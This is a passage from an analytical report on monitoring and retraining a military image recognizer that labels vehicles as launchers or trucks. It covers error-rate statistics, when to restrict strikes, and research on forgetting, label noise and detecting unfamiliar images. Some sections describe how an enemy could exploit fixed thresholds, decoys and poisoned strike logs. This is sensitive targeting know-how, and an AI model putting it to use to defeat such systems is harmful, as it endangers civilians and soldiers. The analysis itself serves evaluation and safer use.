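The calculations so far treat the checked engagements as independent, but the six errors may come from one afternoon, one convoy of pipe trucks or one drone with a scratched lens. Suppose the 40 engagements come from eight flights of five, and errors within a flight have a correlation of 0.5. The standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3, so the 40 checks carry about as much information as 13 independent ones, and the six errors count as two. At a true error rate of 5%, two or more errors in 13 would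 occur about 14% of the time, against 1.4% for six or more in 40, so the case for restriction becomes weak. The same engagement may also reach the staff as a deficiency report, a chat message and a lessons-learned entry, and they should count it only once.

Correct identifications often go uncounted because nobody files a report when a label is right. In March 2021, European countries paused the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine after reports of blood clots. According to *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe*, 30 cases had been reported among about 5 million recipients, a rate the European Medicines Agency judged no higher than in the general population. The agency could make that comparison because it knew how many people had received the vaccine. An analyst who finds six complaints about dust in a lessons-learned database cannot tell whether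 crews used the label 200 times or 20,000 times. Software that logs every label it gives would easily supply that count.

An enemy can change the error rate while the staff are measuring it. If Wald's test has already ended in the recognizer's favour, it will not detect a rise in errors when the enemy starts fitting pipes to lorries. The staff can instead keep the test running and reset the score to zero whenever it falls below zero, so that a good record in June does not offset errors in July.

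*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes an alarm that stays valid however the error rate changes. It uses a second model to label the unchecked cases and a small set of true labels to correct that model's mistakes. But the alarm tracks the average error rate since deployment, which is slow to reflect a sudden rise. If the rate jumped from 5% to 15% after 100 engagements, the average would take another 100 to reach 10%. The method also requires the checked cases to be chosen at random at each step.

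An enemy who learns a fixed rule can exploit it. If three errors in a row trigger a restriction, for example, the enemy can send out three convincing decoys and then move launchers freely. Armed forces therefore have a reason to keep the thresholds secret.

### Acting on one severe report

A single report of a wrong strike is weak evidence about the error rate, however many people died. At a 5% error rate, 200 engagements produce ten errors on average, so there would almost certainly be at least one report whether or not the recognizer met its limit. The severity of the error helps in judging how much harm another one would do.

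One report can still show how an error happens. In 1991, Israeli data showed that the Patriot's tracking drifted the longer the system ran, and it was clear without a sample of missed missiles that a restart would help. If engineers replay the recording of a strike on a water tanker and find that dust makes the recognizer classify most trucks as launchers, they learn more than they would from six unexplained errors.

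The 737 Max is the best-known case for acting after one disaster. A Lion Air jet crashed in October 2018, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a directive about the aircraft on 7 November. FlightGlobal reports that by 3 December the agency had estimated that the design flaw, if uncorrected, could cause up to 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA grounded the aircraft only after a second crash, in March 2019, which brought the deaths to 346. Its head, Steve Dickson, later defended the decision to a congressional committee, and Aerospace America reports that the agency had believed its directive was enough. The FAA did act on one report, but its directive did not remove the cause. The Patriot crews who put their launchers on standby in 2003 had a similar experience.

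Medical regulators long accepted thin evidence of harm. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* found that case reports were part of the evidence for 71% of drug withdrawals between 1953 and 2013. The share fell from 85% in the 1950s to 35% after 2000, although the later figure is based on few products.

The argument against acting on one report is that restrictions kill people too. *Vaccine suspension, risk, and precaution in a pandemic* proposes weighing a suspension by, among other things, how many people it delays and how likely they are to die while they wait. For a recognizer, the equivalents are how many launchers escape and how many people are then killed by each one. Those deaths rarely appear in an inquiry, because nobody can say which launcher would have been destroyed under the old limit. Cases such as the 737 Max are memorable partly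 for the same reason, since a successful grounding leaves no crash to investigate, whether or not it was needed.

The harm from wrong strikes and the harm from missed targets can be compared by counting deaths. Suppose an error rate of 15% rather than 5% would mean 20 more wrong strikes in the next 200 engagements, each killing two people, for 40 deaths. Suppose requiring a second source would prevent those deaths but let ten launchers escape, each of which would kill two people, for 20 deaths. The requirement would then save lives on average only if the chance that the rate is 15% is more than 20/40, or 50%.

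If the staff thought that chance was 10% before the dusty month, one report picked out of 200 engagements leaves it at about 10%. The expected toll is then 4 deaths from carrying on and 20 from restricting. Six errors in 40 random checks would raise the chance to about 65% and the expected toll of carrying on to 26 deaths, which favours the restriction. If a second drone is usually available, so that only one launcher escapes, the threshold for restricting falls to 5%. The staff should then restrict at once, because their initial 10% is already above it.

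The number of reports needed depends heavily on how much harm the restriction causes, which a commander can often reduce by limiting the order to dusty roads near villages, or to vehicles that are not about to fire. The calculation counts a civilian killed by mistake and a soldier killed by an escaped launcher as equal losses, so a commander who gives more weight to the civilian would restrict after fewer reports.

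## Experiments on retraining a recognizer with its field errors

A brigade that stops relying on launcher labels in dust can send its dusty recordings to the engineers, who can add them to the training pictures and retrain the recognizer. Researchers have tested parts of this idea on photographs, thermal video and radar images, and retraining often made the recognizer worse at something else. The army may therefore still need a narrower limit even if the new version works in dust.

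### Forgetting

A neural network stores everything it has learned in one set of internal numbers. Training on new pictures changes those numbers and can make the network worse on old pictures, an effect researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

Nguyen, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Thermal Anti-UAV Detection*, measured this loss in a program that finds drones in thermal video. They trained it on three collections in turn and scored it on the first after each stage, on a scale from 0 to 1. The first collection showed mostly mid-sized drones, the second a wider range of sizes, and the third almost only tiny ones. The score on the first collection was 0.673 after the first stage, 0.640 after the second and 0.068 after the third. The program lost its ability to find the largest drones almost immediately, and its best score on the tiny drones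 was only 0.083.

The third stage changed the network's weights less than the second had, so engineers cannot judge the damage by how much a network has changed. The researchers tentatively suggest that the network's response to large drones was not maintained because the third collection contained none. The change in drone size may not explain the whole loss, because the researchers also changed the training method. In the second stage they penalized the network whenever its output departed from the old version's, and in the third they dropped that penalty and used different training settings.

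Mixing 300 old images into the third stage, 75 from each of four size groups, raised the final score on the first collection from 0.068 to 0.451. That is still a third below the starting score, and each figure comes from a single training run. An army can use this remedy only if someone kept the old images. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* describes the same difficulty in adding new target types to a radar recognizer. In *P-SER* (2026), a test on simulated radar echoes, every method that added target types without the complete old data forgot some of the earlier types.

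Retraining for new driving conditions causes the same forgetting. In *Domain-Incremental Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving under Adverse Driving Conditions*, Muralidhara, Schuster and Stricker (2025) trained a program to assign every pixel of a street scene to a class such as road or car. They trained it on clear daytime pictures, then on pictures of night, snow, rain and fog. Its score on the clear pictures fell from 61.5 to 41.6 out of 100. A program that learned from both collections together scored 62.0 on the clear pictures and 61.4 on the others, so engineers can avoid this forgetting when they have all the data and time to start again. When the researchers mixed in artificially generated clear-weather pictures to replace the missing ones, the clear-weather score fell to 29.9, lower than with no old pictures at all.

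Their own solution was to keep a separate network for each condition and use a small program to choose between them. Training the bad-weather network doesn't change the clear-weather network, so the clear-weather network's validity limit still holds whenever the program chooses correctly. The program always chose correctly between the clear and adverse collections, but only 77% of the time among five kinds of simulated weather.

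### Cases that an update breaks

An update can also introduce new errors while it improves the average. Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, counted these "negative flips", cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. They trained one network on half of the 1,000 categories in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and a larger network on all of them. On the original categories, the error rate fell from 25.55% to 22.32%, but 6.14% of the test images were ones that the old network got right and the new one got wrong. Among 25,000 test images, that is about 1,535 new errors against about 2,340 corrections. A test report that gave only the average would show the net gain of about 800 images but not the new errors.

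The new errors introduced by retraining matter to crews who have learned when to trust the old version. If that version reliably recognized water tankers from the side, crews may have stopped zooming in to check them, and could then miss the updated version's mistakes.

Ricci and colleagues reduced the flips by rewarding the new network for keeping the old one's correct answers. In 3.5% to 3.8% of cases, their best versions were still wrong where the old network had been right. They made the tests deliberately severe by training each network from scratch and doubling the number of categories, so a small update may cause fewer flips.

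If engineers could predict which cases an update will break, they could send those cases to a person or to the old version. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) tests possible warning signs in language models, including how far the update moved the model's answer, and no single sign worked generally. That evidence concerns text, but it suggests engineers still have reason to rerun the old cases after updating a recognizer.

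### Wrong labels in the field data

Most of the radar evidence comes from MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten military vehicle types. In its standard operating condition, a network trains on images taken with the radar looking down at 17 degrees and is tested on images taken at 15 degrees. Modern networks score about 99% on this test. In the extended operating conditions, the test images differ more from the training images, with steeper angles, different versions of the same vehicle or added noise.

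Fu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition*, deliberately mislabelled some of the training images. With ordinary training in the standard condition, accuracy was 86.4% when a random 20% of the labels were wrong and 77.9% when 40% were. When labels were instead swapped between similar types, such as the T-62 and T-72 tanks, accuracy was higher at 20% (94.5%) but slightly lower at 40% (76.9%).

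The loss was greater in an extended condition, with 30% random wrong labels and a test that included vehicle versions absent from training. Ordinary training reached 58.2% accuracy, while the researchers' own method, which replaces suspicious labels with its own estimates, reached 81.6%. Part of the remaining error comes from the unfamiliar versions, but this test had no comparison with clean labels to show how much.

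Fu and colleagues scattered their wrong labels across the training set. The errors in a brigade's strike log would be more harmful because they would all be images that had already fooled the recognizer. In the earlier example of a dusty month, the staff checked a random 40 of 200 engagements and found 6 misidentifications. If the other 160 have the same 15% error rate, 24 more vehicles in the log would still be wrongly labeled as launchers. Engineers who retrained the recognizer on the whole log would give it 6 corrected examples of its mistake and 24 uncorrected ones.

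### Too few examples

Engineers could train only on the 40 checked images, but these may be too few. *An Interpretable Two-Stage Feature Decomposition Method for Deep Learning-based SAR ATR* (2025) reports more than 96% accuracy on MSTAR with 20 images of each vehicle type, but only 63.5% on a harder set of six aircraft types with ten images of each.

Tests on MSTAR probably make small samples look better than they are. When Shaya blanked out the vehicle in every MSTAR image, a network still named the right type 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. The network could often identify the vehicle from the background alone, which it could not do from a road in a war zone.

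The mix of examples matters as well as the number. Shaya's networks that had trained on only 30 of 40 vehicle types at a steep test angle identified the other ten correctly 9.0% of the time, mistaking most of them for one of the 30. Networks that had seen no types at that angle identified the ten correctly 22.4% of the time. The first group had apparently learned that any image from the steep angle must show one of those 30 types. When the training and test angles were only 15 degrees apart, the partial examples lowered accuracy only slightly, from 71.0% to 68.6%.

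Crews who send in only their recognizer's mistakes create the same imbalance. Every dusty picture they supply shows a truck that the recognizer called a launcher, so the retrained network may learn to label any vehicle in dust a truck. It would then stop raising false alarms in dust, but it would also stop finding launchers there. Since nobody strikes or checks a vehicle labelled "truck", the repair would look like a success. Engineers therefore also need dusty pictures of real launchers, including those the old version identified correctly.

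### Why the old limit lapses

A validity limit measured on one network could be badly wrong for another, even if both were trained on the same data. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, a study led from U.S. Navy and Air Force laboratories, Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) trained 50 networks on the same simulated radar images with the same procedure, varying only the random starting numbers. The networks' accuracy ranged from 70% to 87% on real MSTAR images from similar angles, and from 11% to 96% on 114 images from a much steeper angle.

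Nguyen and colleagues started retraining from the old network, as engineers usually do, and it lost 90% of its original score, even though starting there should make the new network more similar to the old one. The invented limit for software version 2.1 is therefore not a reliable guide to version 2.2, even in clear air.

### A retest that covers old and new conditions

| Test images | Comparison | Fault it can reveal |
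|---|---|---|
| Stored clear-air images, grouped by range, time of day and vehicle type | New version's error rate in each group against the published limit | Forgetting |
| The same stored images | Old and new answers, image by image | Newly broken cases |
| Dusty images from flights that supplied no training pictures | Error rates for trucks and launchers separately | Too few or one-sided examples |
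| Clear and dusty images with the vehicle blanked out | Accuracy against guessing | Reliance on the background |

Engineers should split recordings into training and test sets by flight rather than by frame, because successive frames of one truck are nearly identical. If some of these frames are in each set, the network can score well on the test by memorizing that truck. People must also check the test labels independently of the recognizer.

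Stored images let engineers retest the old conditions without new flights. The set needs enough images of each condition, because the earlier figure of 59 error-free trials applies separately to every condition for which the army wants the same assurance. The set stops being a fair test if engineers use it to choose among several retrained versions. Someone who trained Rainey's 50 networks and published the best score would report 87%, although the average was 79%, and part of that difference could be luck. A separate office should keep some images that the developers never see.

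Suppose the 1,980 trucks in the desert example use the road every day. The old recognizer would falsely label about 20 of them as launchers on a clear day and 158 on a dusty one. A retrained version that mislabels 3% of trucks in clear air and 2% in dust would falsely label about 59 and 40. If one day in ten is dusty, the old version makes about 337 false labels in ten days and the new one about 574. Retraining cuts the errors in dust by three quarters but raises the total by 70%. The brigade would do better to use the new version only on dusty days, with a separate limit for each version.

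### Detecting unfamiliar images

A recognizer might also warn its users when an image is unlike anything in its training, regardless of the limits stated in its manual. Rainey and colleagues tested one way to do this. A network turns each image into a list of numbers before it chooses a label. The method measures the distance from a new image's list to the closest list from a reference set that resembles the training images. It flags the image if that distance is larger than for 99% of the reference images.

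The method flagged every photograph of a small household-type object and every image of random noise. It did much worse on vehicles. With four representative networks, it flagged 16% to 32% of the real MSTAR images from familiar angles, and those flags caught only 23% to 56% of the networks' errors. For the most accurate network, it flagged 336 correct identifications and missed 76 wrong ones. It also flagged about 50% to 90% of the clean simulated images, although the networks identified more than 90% of those images correctly. The researchers concluded that such flags cannot replace a measurement of performance.

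*Open Horizons* (2025) reports on four methods of detecting unknown objects, used with three image networks and set to reject 95% of those objects. At that setting, the combinations also rejected between 38% and 95% of known objects, so a brigade using the best one would lose more than a third of its usable labels.

Deliberate interference is harder still to detect. *TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) tested detection methods on images altered slightly to mislead the classifier. Several strong methods did little better than random guessing with at least one of four networks, though not always the same one. Combining three different warning signals gave the best average result with all four. The attacks targeted only the classifier, so an enemy who knew about the detector could probably do better.

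These methods can therefore supplement a written limit by catching large surprises, such as a failed sensor or an entirely new kind of scene. Crews can check a limit based on visibility or viewing angle without relying on the network. For example, an altered image that fools the network does not change the reading on a visibility meter.

### When an enemy chooses the conditions

In these experiments the researchers chose the conditions, and the targets did not adapt to the results. Nguyen and colleagues caution that their videos show mostly commercial quadcopters in semi-controlled airspace, so their findings may not apply to drones that try to evade detection. Even changes not meant to deceive are difficult to handle. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), which introduced the collection of 40 civilian vehicle types that Shaya used, reports no good method for handling changes of scene and viewing angle.

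An enemy can also choose to face the recognizer in the conditions where it performs worst. When Muralidhara and colleagues trained one network on five kinds of simulated weather and light in succession, it averaged 63 out of 100 across them but scored only 29 at night. Drivers encounter night only as often as it normally occurs, but an enemy who discovered the weakness would move at night, so the recognizer's score in the field would be closer to 29 than to 63.

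Unlike dust, an enemy can adapt to a retrained recognizer, for example by replacing a camouflage net once drones start recognizing it. The value of retraining then depends on how long the enemy takes to notice, which researchers cannot measure with a fixed set of images. An enemy can also influence the training data. Decoys that draw strikes may be logged as launchers, which would train the next version to find decoys. Fu and colleagues assigned wrong labels at random or by similarity, rather than choosing the ones that would do the most damage.

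The experiments also leave out the crew. By zooming in or comparing the image with a radio intercept, operators may catch many of the errors that count against the network in a laboratory, but they may stop checking if they hear that engineers have fixed the recognizer.
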